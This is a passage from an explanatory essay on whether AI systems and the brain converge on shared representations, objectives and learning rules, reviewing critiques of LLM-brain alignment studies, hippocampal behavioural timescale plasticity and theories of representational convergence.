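*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters by comparing GPT2-XL with a model that had no information about the words. That model used only a signal that was similar for sentences in the same passage and unrelated between passages. On shuffled data, it outperformed GPT2-XL in both passage experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On the story recordings, it explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

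They then kept each passage whole, so that all of it was either in the fitting data or in the test. GPT2-XL now explained only 3.2% of the variance in one experiment and 3.7% in the other. (These figures aren't adjusted for noise, so they can't be set directly against the original 100%.) Even this smaller score came mostly from simple features:

| Features, added one after another | Share of GPT2-XL's score explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
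|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Word meanings, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Which sense of a word applies ("mouse" as animal or device) | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Sentence length and position explained 98% of the untrained model's surprising score in one experiment and all of it in the other. An untrained network still encodes both, because its design marks each word's position and its summed activity grows with the number of words. The score therefore does not support the idea that transformers are brain-like before they learn anything.

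A word's position in the sentence explained 82% of the trained model's score on the electrode recordings. GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the stories when tested with proper train-test splits.

The remaining match between language models and these brain recordings is therefore small, and most of it concerns the meanings of individual words. Word meanings are part of language, so a model that organises them as the brain does has captured something real. But much older and simpler word lists capture this nearly as well, so the features that made language models seem special add little. Feghhi and colleagues note that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in datasets with many hours of recording per person.

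### The replies

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the criticism to many more models. Their 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the apparent match between models and brains in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". In the milder version published in Nature Communications in 2026, they attribute some of the match to these problems and say that many studies in the field avoid them.

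The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the Goldstein study, had asked for roughly that change. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase accepts that shuffling undermined two core results of the 2021 paper: that models which read only forwards, like GPT-2, beat models which use the words on both sides, and that a model's skill at prediction is linked to its fit to the brain. But Nastase checked several other papers, including Goldstein's, and found that most had kept neighbouring data together. Nastase also thinks the three datasets are unusual, with few people and rather artificial texts.

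The link with prediction skill holds up in better data. Nastase points out that Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, found it in about 100 people, in both brain scans and magnetic recordings. Antonello and Huth also found it, but argued that others misinterpret it. So the re-analyses removed one famous demonstration of the correlation, but other evidence for it remains, and the argument about what causes it still stands.

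Not everyone who co-wrote the 2021 study defends its original claims. Idan Blank, one of its co-authors, is also a senior author of Feghhi's critique. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which Blank wrote with three others from the 2021 team, claims only "at least some correspondence" between the models' representations and the brain's. Goldstein's group has stayed closer to its original position. Its paper *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that the order of a language model's layers matches the order in which activity unfolds in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, and presents this as evidence of shared computation.

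### Brain activity before a word

Goldstein's other evidence, the brain activity before a word is heard, has a different weakness, which is that neighbouring words are correlated. In a detective story, for example, the word before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock". An encoding model that uses "Holmes" to predict earlier brain activity may therefore succeed only because that activity is a response to "Sherlock", even if the listener never guessed that "Holmes" was coming.

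Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, checked this by running the same analysis on things that can't predict. They first reproduced both of Goldstein's findings in magnetic brain recordings of people listening to stories, then replaced the brain data with the sound of the speech. A word's numbers still predicted the sound before that word, and in the more natural recordings they predicted it better when the word was easy to guess. Fixed lists of word meanings also produced both effects.

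Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule this out by removing word pairs that occurred more than once. Schönmann and colleagues did the same and still found the effect in the sound, so removing repeated pairs isn't enough.

Listeners may still predict upcoming words, and the evidence for this doesn't come only from language models. Decades of experiments, going back to 1980 work on sentences with unexpected words, have found that people read predictable words faster and that the brain responds differently to surprising ones. Some of these effects may reflect the effort of fitting an odd word into a sentence after hearing it. The experiments also don't show that people learned their language by predicting words.

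### Do better models still fit better?

Some comparisons still find that larger or better models are more similar to the brain. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that among 23 models, larger ones and those trained on more text were more similar to brain scans. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with scans of people who had heard a story, and reports that better models had a more brain-like order of layers.

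Other work suggests that the match with the brain stops improving early, somewhat as it did in vision. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in prediction didn't improve the match. However, Feghhi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled data, so it is weak evidence for a plateau.

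Recent studies have tested whether next-word prediction explains the fit between language models and brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models predicted activity across a wide network in all three languages, which is good evidence that the match isn't a quirk of three small datasets. But surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model rates each word, did not follow the same pattern across layers as the fit to the brain. The paper presents this as evidence against prediction as the main explanation. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) traced which earlier words matter for next-word prediction and which matter for the fit to the brain. Prediction relied on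 the very latest and very earliest words, while the fit to the brain depended on a broader stretch of recent ones.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to match brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same texts. These models got worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that a model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language. A more cautious reading is that the features brains and models share are useful, as Antonello and Huth would expect. The experiment also shows that a model can predict words well without matching brain activity well, at least on the texts used for training.

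### Training one network in different ways

Most of these studies compare ready-made models, which differ in size, design and training text all at once. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They also taught 102 adults a small artificial language over seven days and scanned them on the first day. The learners judged whether sentences were grammatical and learned after each answer whether they were right.

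The researchers then trained copies of one small transformer on the same language. One copy learned to predict the next word, another learned the grammar task from the correct answers, and a third learned it only from rewards. All three learned their tasks well, and the two grammar models scored higher than the people, who reached 79%.

The prediction model matched the brain best, explaining the largest share of brain activity that no other model explained. A grammar model should have matched best if the learner's task determined the brain's representations. When the team trained ten copies from different random starting points, the prediction model matched much the same brain areas each time (an average correlation of 0.87 between maps for its first layer), while the model that learned from correct answers did not (0.11). The reward model showed no significant match, although it averaged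 96% on the task.

This is the best evidence so far that the training goal matters, because the network's design stayed the same. It also shows that a network can master a task without resembling the brain. But the prediction model may instead have matched better because it kept more information, whatever the brain's goal was. To predict every word, a network has to keep track of a great deal about the sentence, whereas a grammar judgement needs only a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues also point out that the models' training material differed along with their goals, and that their results don't show prediction to be necessary or sufficient for human learning.

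The team also tried to forecast how well each person would judge new sentences on day 7. Forecasts from early behaviour alone correlated 0.27 with the actual scores. Adding the brain activity that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, but adding the activity that matched the prediction model did not improve it significantly. People may well learn a language from both kinds of signal.

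### Verdicts on representation, objective and learning rule

The evidence partly confirms that language models and the brain share representations. Different groups have used language models to predict brain activity during natural stories, with sound methods and in several languages. The claim of a near-perfect match has failed, because a signal containing no words did better on the same test. In the re-analysed recordings, the meaning of single words accounts for much of the remaining match, and it is unclear how much the models share with the brain beyond that. The match is also weaker evidence of convergence than it would be for a system that learned on its own, because language models learn from text people wrote and can pick up distinctions that human brains put there.

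Researchers disagree about whether the brain and the models share an objective. Models that predict words better also tend to fit brain data better, and Yang's experiment favours prediction over two other objectives. But if the models had learned generally useful features, that would explain both results about as well. The idea that people predict words is older than these models, so in this case AI gave neuroscientists a new way to test an existing theory.

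The claim that language models and the brain share a learning rule remains untested. These models learned by backpropagation, and nearly all the recordings come from adults using a language they had known for years. Even Yang and colleagues compared their models with scans from a single day, so they could not follow how the learners' brains changed.

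## Techniques and brain mechanisms with no known match

Every case so far began with someone reporting a match, so these cases can't show how often engineers and evolution arrive at different solutions. Several of the most successful AI techniques have no established counterpart in the brain, and the brain has mechanisms that AI doesn't use.

### AI techniques without a counterpart

Exact weight sharing has the least support. Lindsay notes that cells tuned to a particular angle appear all over the brain's map of the visual field, but clearly not because their synapses share weights. Pogodin and colleagues proposed a sleep phase as a possible substitute. In their simulation of 100 neurons that received a new input every 150 milliseconds, the weights became nearly equal within minutes. Adding the sleep phase to networks without weight sharing also improved their fit to recordings from the visual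 cortex. However, the proposal assumes that an earlier brain area can send the same repeating patterns to all of these neurons.

Adaptive optimisers are another standard tool. Engineers usually train large networks with a method such as Adam, published in 2014, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its slope and v for the square of its slope, and updates the weight by

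w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady slope of 2 and another has a steady slope of 0.02. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so both weights move by about η.

*Synaptic Dynamics Realize First-order Adaptive Learning and Weight Symmetry* (Yang and Li, 2022) describes a model synapse that could approximate Adam using two kinds of chemical. The balance between two forms of the first chemical tracks the average gradient. Every signal to strengthen or weaken the synapse uses up some of the second, which the cell slowly replaces, so a run of large changes makes the next ones smaller. With a steady gradient g, the second chemical settles at 1/(|g| + ε), exactly the factor that Adam uses, but the match is only approximate when the gradient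 fluctuates. The model performed about as well as Adam, but it assumes that the synapse already receives the gradient, and how a synapse could get it is still an open problem.

The closest evidence from real synapses is about differences in their learning rates. Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, trained networks with noisy connections and penalized the energy used to make them reliable. The more reliable connections had more active inputs and lower learning rates, and existing recordings of real synapses are consistent with both patterns.

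A theory that synapses perform Bayesian inference predicts the same patterns, because a connection should change less when there is already good evidence for its current strength. The 2025 paper *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* describes an AI method with a very similar rule. But Malkin and colleagues note that saving energy could produce these patterns without Bayesian inference. Either way, the data support only the general idea that learning rates differ between synapses, not the much stronger claim that the brain uses Adam.

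A brain would need a stored record of its past activity to run backpropagation through time, and nobody has found one. Reverse replay in the hippocampus looks like a candidate, but nobody has shown that it delivers an error signal to each synapse for each past moment.

The fourth technique is attention over a long text. A language model keeps an entry for every token (a word or part of a word) and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that is about 50 million comparisons each time the model applies attention. A person who has just read that much can't consult every word of it. Murray describes two proposals for how the brain might compute something like attention. One involves astrocytes, cells that support neurons, and the other involves short-lived Hebbian changes in synapses. Murray found no conclusive evidence that the brain uses either method.

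In *The brain-AI convergence*, Ohmae and Ohmae (2025) nevertheless describe the neocortex as "attention-based" and argue that transformers independently arrived at a similar computation. Their argument relies mainly on both systems learning by predicting what comes next, which is little evidence of how either one stores the past. They also acknowledge that a transformer, unlike the brain, takes in whole sentences at once. Earlier translation networks were more brain-like because they read one word at a time and had to compress the sentence into a fixed-size memory. According to Murray, this brain-like feature limited their performance.

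### Behavioural timescale plasticity

Hebb's rule does not easily link events seconds apart. In standard experiments, a synapse changes only if the two cells it connects are active within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually over dozens of repetitions. *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (Bittner, Milstein and colleagues, 2017) described a form of plasticity in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, that requires neither such close timing nor so many repetitions.

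Researchers recorded the voltage inside single CA1 neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. At first, none of the 27 neurons they analysed fired at any particular place. Then each neuron had one or more plateau potentials, which are long, calcium-driven electrical events in the dendrites. These occurred naturally in seven neurons, and the researchers triggered them in the other 20. On later laps, each neuron fired at a particular place on the track, called its place field. A natural place field needed a plateau on only 1.4 laps on average.

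The neuron's voltage now began to rise an average of 3.8 seconds before the mouse reached the spot where the plateau had occurred. This violates Hebb's rule, because the neuron had been almost silent along that stretch just before the plateau, so the inputs that grew stronger had not helped make it fire.

If the learning window is a fixed number of seconds, a mouse that runs faster covers more ground within it and should end up with a wider place field. Measured fields were about 25 centimetres wider for every extra 10 centimetres per second of running speed, which implies a window of seconds. With a window of tens of milliseconds, speed would have had almost no effect on width. Once a field had formed, its width no longer depended on the mouse's speed.

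The team then reproduced the effect in brain slices, using just five pairings of a weak input with a plateau. When the two coincided, the synapses became about three times as strong. With a gap of t seconds between them, the extra strength shrank by a factor of roughly

exp(−t/1.31) if the input came first

exp(−t/0.69) if the plateau came first

An input one second before the plateau gained about 47% of the maximum extra strength, and an input one second after it gained about 23%.

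AI theory had anticipated part of this. In Bittner and colleagues' model, each active synapse keeps a local signal that fades over about a second, and the plateau sends a second signal through the cell. The overlap between the two signals determines how much the synapse changes. The local signal is much like an eligibility trace, and the researchers cite Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper among the theories that this kind of plasticity could implement.

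But the plateau occurs within a single neuron, whereas the reward error in temporal-difference (TD) learning is broadcast to all of them. One plateau can be enough to create a place field, and it also strengthens inputs that arrive after it. An ordinary eligibility trace gives no credit to states visited after the reward. AI programs that use experience replay can also store an event after a single occurrence, but they keep it in ordinary computer memory and change the network's weights only gradually.

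Later experiments showed that plateaus can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that weak inputs tend to strengthen and strong ones to weaken, so a new plateau can reshape an existing place field. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, modelled this with one eligibility trace for strengthening and another for weakening.

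Interventions support the basic finding. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single CA1 neurons at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the neurons came to represent those places. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) altered an enzyme that normally stays active after the event that switches it on. This severely impaired the plasticity, so the enzyme may help keep the window open for seconds.

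In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 2,511 CA1 neurons in ten mice for a week. Of the cells with a place field on the first day, about 35% had it in the same location on the second day, and about 6% kept it there all week. But stable cells accumulated, and by the end of the week they made up most of the active place cells.

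Even the stable cells seemed to relearn their fields every day. They started each session with weak activity. Only 52% met the criteria for a place cell before a sudden strong burst that looked like a new plateau, and all of them did afterwards. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus preserves a memory mainly by making the same cells more likely to relearn the same place, and less by fixing the strengths of their synapses. A trained AI network, in contrast, normally keeps its weights until someone trains it again. The team inferred the plateaus from calcium signals, which are less direct evidence than the voltage recordings of 2017.

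Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity may not be limited to cells that represent places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar signs of it in cells that represented non-spatial information. But whether it operates outside CA1 is still an open question, according to the 2026 review *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*.

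Learning over seconds might not always need a separate plasticity rule. *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that irregular firing and bursts can let ordinary timing-based plasticity work on the timescale of behaviour.

### Spikes and neuromodulators

Most AI networks also leave out features of the brain that neuroscientists have known about for much longer. An artificial unit passes on a single number, whereas a neuron sends pulses, or spikes, whose pattern and frequency can both carry information. Spikes may just be a practical way for cells to send signals over long distances, in which case leaving them out makes little difference to an AI network.

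Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread widely in the brain and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. AI has an equivalent for the reward error signaled by one of them, dopamine, but usually not for neuromodulators' other effects. Quanta Magazine reports that molecules released from different branches of the same cell can affect whether a mouse runs or stops. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy's group is trying to add some of this variety to artificial networks, and found in preliminary work that artificial neurons learned better when they fired at different rates.

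### From the brain to the machine

Some ideas have gone from neuroscience to AI. In 1992 David Heeger proposed divisive normalisation to explain why a neuron in the visual cortex responds less to its preferred pattern when another pattern is laid over it. In its simplest form, the neuron's input is divided by the total input to its group plus a constant:

response = input / (constant + total input to the group)

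With a constant of 10, an input of 10 on its own gives a response of 10/20 = 0.5. If a neighbour receives an input of 20, the response falls to 10/40 = 0.25.

In 2012, AlexNet rescaled each unit's activity using the activity of a group of units, a method its designers said was inspired by real neurons. Engineers soon dropped that method, but later networks used batch normalisation and layer normalisation, which also rescale a unit's activity, using statistics from a group of examples or units. Their inventors wanted to make training faster and more stable, so these methods may be a loose case of convergence. The evidence is weak, though, because the earlier, brain-inspired idea was already well known in AI.

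Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have used locality-sensitive hashing to search large collections. It gives similar items similar short codes, so a search only has to examine items whose codes match. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha pointed out that the fruit fly's smell circuit does something similar. Signals from about 50 types of input neuron spread to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up roughly six randomly chosen inputs. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, and the remaining 100 or so cells act as a tag for the odor.

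The usual computer method compresses the data, but the fly expands it 40-fold and then keeps only the strongest responses. The three researchers tested the fly's method on collections of images and word data, and it found similar items more accurately than standard random hashing. This is fairly good evidence of convergence on the general idea, because computer scientists had not copied the fly and anatomists had mapped its wiring for other reasons. But the fly's version was new to engineers, and the test didn't show that it beats hashing methods that learn from data.

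### Why there are too many reported matches

The literature probably overrepresents matches between AI techniques and brain mechanisms, because researchers most easily find mechanisms for which they already have equations, and AI supplies many of those equations. Jerome Lettvin wrote of neuroscience in 1988, in a passage Murray quotes, that "we must know what to look for in order to recognize it". The dopamine recordings behind distributional learning are a good example.

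Failed searches are also less likely to be published. Suppose 40 laboratories each look for a technique that the brain doesn't use, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, two will wrongly report finding it. If the other 38 publish nothing, readers see two discoveries and no failures. Nobody knows the real numbers, because unpublished searches leave no record. The large study of grid cells in trained networks is a rare case in which researchers counted the failures, which far outnumbered the successes.

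Flexible fitting adds to the problem by making quite different systems look alike. Researchers can measure this effect by applying the methods to a system they already understand.

### Checks on systems with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, on a complete simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors.

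First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as researchers damage part of a brain to see what it does. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 it kept every game from starting. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, but none of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each carries out a simple operation that one game needs and the others don't.

The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. In a brain, such a result could easily be mistaken for a brightness code. Another method, which infers influence from the order of activity, found some true connections but missed an obvious one. The analyses found plenty of real structure, such as the chip's clock signal, but did not explain how the chip processes information.

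A chip differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They also note that testing a specific hypothesis would be easier, for example by looking for a circuit that adds numbers. This is a good argument for borrowing equations from AI, even though it biases researchers towards the matches they expect. Without a hypothesis, researchers using the same methods may find many patterns and explain very little.

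*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested the similarity scores that researchers use to compare networks with brains. The study replaced brain recordings with activity from a known network, then checked whether the scores identified that network's design among six candidates, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. The data had no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates, so the test was much easier than a real experiment.

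Encoding models based on linear regression identified most layers correctly but got several wrong. For example, they matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. From that result, a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that the system contained feedback loops. A second method, centered kernel alignment, compares patterns of similarity between images without fitting a mapping. It always ranked the correct design first, though sometimes by a small margin.

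The researchers then made the test more realistic by leaving out the exact design and asking only whether the hidden network used convolution or attention. They compared it with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. With both methods, the two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer, so the researchers couldn't reliably identify even this basic feature. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from the macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet trained from a different starting point. Such scores may therefore already reveal nearly as much about a brain's design as they can.

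Large amounts of data don't solve the problem. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements with realistic variability, then fitted all 20 networks to those. Even with millions of judgements, the network that had generated the data fitted best less than 80% of the time. Chance was 5%, so the method works to some extent, but its errors were consistently biased towards certain networks.

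Part of the cause was the fitting, which changed how each network arranged the pictures and made the networks harder to tell apart. More flexible fitting raised the scores but made the right network harder to identify. This study used behavioural data, and brain recordings have more complicated noise.

Choosing better test images can help tell models apart. Han and colleagues found that natural images distinguished networks better than texture and noise images, which Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that in simulations, images chosen to make the models disagree identified the true model more often than random images did.

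## Whether the record shows that few practical learning methods exist

Some researchers have drawn sweeping conclusions from the matches between AI and the brain. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020), the mathematician David Mumford describes parallels between neural networks and mammalian brains, and conjectures that all future AI will have to use the same algorithms. The view that few practical learning methods exist combines at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

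| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A hard task allows only a few good representations | Systems with different designs, data and learning rules end up with the same representation |
| Only a few families of learning algorithm work at large scale | Engineers seriously try many kinds, and nearly all fail for reasons that tuning can't fix |
| Evolution and engineers both found those families | The brain's learning rule matches one that engineers devised without copying it |
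| Present AI already contains the brain's main learning method | The cortex learns by the rule that current AI uses, and a machine with that rule learns as much as a person from similar experience |

Finding the same learning rule in a brain and a machine would show that evolution and engineers both reached it, but many other rules could also work.

If a hard task pushes every good learner towards the same representation, finding that representation in the brain is little evidence of how the brain learned it. For example, Leutenegger's four learning rules fitted the higher visual areas about equally well.

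### General learners and innate structure

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell argues for one general learning method on three grounds. First, genes hold limited information and every extra piece of innate circuitry has a drawback, so evolution should favour a compact learning system over many ready-made skills. Second, the areas of the cortex share a similar layout and can take over one another's work. Third, by 2015, simple learning algorithms on fast chips had come to dominate tests of vision and speech, and had learned some features that resemble those in the cortex. Cannell concludes that such algorithms are a path to human-level AI, and perhaps the only one.

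The best evidence for the second premise is a study published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed cells tuned to edges and supported sight, though less well than the normal visual cortex. Some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes process these sounds partly in the visual cortex. *How uniform is the neocortex?* also describes a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five and went on to graduate from college. But the essay cautions that developmental triggers might explain this adaptability, since signals from the eyes could switch on a built-in program for making a visual area wherever they arrive.

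*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) starts from the same limit on genes and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, so its capacity is about 600,000 times too small, and genes must instead encode rules for wiring a brain. A general learner would fit within that limit, but so would compact rules that build a lot of specific structure.

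Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from such structure. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection favours abilities present at birth because, if two species end up equally capable but one is born with 98% of its adult ability and the other needs a month of learning to get there, the first will usually outcompete the second.

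Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that extracts regularities from the world over generations, and learning as an inner loop within one lifetime. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both. A trained network might therefore resemble the adult visual cortex because gradient descent reached the same result as natural selection, even if the network and the brain learn in completely different ways.

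Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues for a reasonable middle position, in which much the same learning system serves different species and innate reward signals steer what it learns, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception. This fits Cannell's evidence from the cortex and much of Zador's evidence from behaviour, but it leaves open which algorithm the learning system runs.

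### Why harder tasks might have fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argued for what they called the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Primates and some networks can recognise objects in cluttered scenes. Cao and Yamins reasoned that if few kinds of system can do this, the primate brain and those networks probably resemble each other in the ways that matter for the task.

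Part of the argument that few practical learning methods exist is true by definition. If task A counts as harder than task B when every system that can do A can also do B, then A can't have more solutions than B. But even if a task has few solutions, they may be as different as hummingbirds and helicopters, which can both hover.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that for some networks, solutions to a hard task do have to be similar. Their main example uses units that pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero. Each unit leaves a bend in the next layer's response at the point where it switches on. A linear mapping can stretch or rotate a pattern of activity, but it can't add or remove a bend. So if a linear mapping relates two networks both before and after such a step, their bends must fall in the same places, which means that their individual units match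 apart from scale. The theorem guarantees that

share of units that match ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number whose switching the task requires. If a layer has 100 units and no network could do the task with fewer than 60 of them switching, at least 60% have a partner in the other network.

Under a second theorem, if two networks without redundant units agree up to a linear mapping at a late layer, their units must also match at all the earlier layers being compared, except in rare cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

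The theorems depend on conditions that may not hold. Nobody has shown that brains are minimal in this sense, though Yamins and Nayebi speculate that saving energy would push them towards minimality. Nor has anyone ruled out that learning steers networks towards the rare exceptions. The second theorem also assumes agreement at the late layer. Brain-similarity scores in vision have levelled off well below a perfect match, so either the measurements are poor or real brains and networks don't meet the conditions.

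The theorems also apply to finished solutions, regardless of the process that produced them. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made recurrent networks' activity more similar across training runs but their weights more different. This is good evidence that hard tasks constrain representations, but it also shows that constraining representations does little to constrain the connections, let alone the rule that set them.

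### Networks that come to agree

Contravariance concerns systems that do the same task, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on one representation of the world. They argue that pictures and text both reflect the same reality, so a learner good enough at modeling either will recover the same underlying structure. Training on more tasks should leave fewer representations that suit all of them, and larger networks should be more likely to find the best one.

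To test this, Huh and colleagues listed each picture's nearest neighbours in a network, the pictures that the network represents most similarly, and measured how much these lists overlapped between networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the pictures.

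Some of the evidence for convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of items to see how similar unrelated representations would look. When an item's ten nearest neighbours are chosen from 1,000 other items, two unrelated networks share 1% of those neighbours by chance, on average. But for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, the chance score rises with the number of units, so larger networks look more alike even when they are unrelated.

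Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds a second bias. Two networks of 12 layers offer 144 pairs, while two of 48 layers offer 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a close match by chance. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

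The remaining evidence is for a weaker kind of convergence: networks increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. This supports the claim about representations, but it provides almost no evidence about how many learning algorithms could produce such representations, because nearly all of these networks learned by gradient descent from pictures and text that people had chosen or made.

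### Why almost any learner follows the gradient

In 2023 Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argued more directly that any system that improves through small changes must make changes that correlate with the gradient, and that research on synapses has therefore always been a search for ways to approximate gradients.

The mathematics is short. Let g be the gradient of the error E, and let Δw be the list of small changes to the weights. Over a small enough step, each weight contributes its slope times its change:

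change in E ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + …

This sum also equals −|g| |Δw| cos θ, where |g| and |Δw| are the lengths of the two lists and θ is the angle between the change and the steepest way downhill. The lengths are positive, so the error can fall only if cos θ is positive, which means θ is less than 90°.

Suppose a network has two weights with slopes of 3 and −4, so the steepest way down is to lower the first weight and raise the second. These four changes all have a length of 0.1:

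| Change to the two weights | Change in error | Angle from steepest descent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.06, +0.08 | −0.50 | 0° |
| −0.10, 0 | −0.30 | 53° |
| +0.06, +0.08 | −0.14 | 74° |
| +0.10, 0 | +0.30 | 127° |

The change at 74° moves the first weight the wrong way but still lowers the error. Every change that lowers the error points partly downhill, whatever produced it. A learner could change its weights at random and keep only the changes that lower the error, and by this standard it would be following the gradient.

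So a brain that gets better at something in small steps follows gradients almost automatically. This is weak evidence that the brain and AI share a method, because it would be equally true if they didn't. The approximation above can fail for large, sudden changes. Behavioural timescale plasticity, which can triple a synapse's strength after a few pairings, may be an example.

The size of the angle is much more informative. A random change to n weights typically has a cos θ of about ±1/√n. For a million weights, that is ±1/1,000, so a random step that happens to lower the error lowers it about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. Backpropagation does better because it computes the gradient exactly. Nobody has measured the angle in a learning brain. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett says it is still an open question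 how closely learning in the cortex resembles backpropagation.

Gradients may also be easy to compute. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, the basic requirement of the theory behind *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* is a neuron that receives two signals at different times, one carrying input and the other an error. The cerebellum has this arrangement, and the loops between visual areas V1 and V2 resemble it. If such a simple circuit is enough, many different mechanisms could follow a gradient fairly well.

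The number of "families" depends on how broadly a family is defined. If every method that improves by small steps belongs to one family, the claim that few families exist is true almost by definition. But if predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and backpropagation count separately, engineers have already shown that more than one method can train a large network on ImageNet.

### No free lunch

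Some mathematical results seem to rule out a universal learning method. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning algorithm does badly on some kind of data.

For example, suppose someone turns over the first two cards in a row of three and has to guess whether the third is black or white. If all eight rows are equally likely, the third card is black half the time whatever the first two were, so every strategy scores 50%, including one that ignores the cards. But if neighbouring cards match 80% of the time, guessing the colour of the second card scores 80% and guessing the opposite scores 20%.

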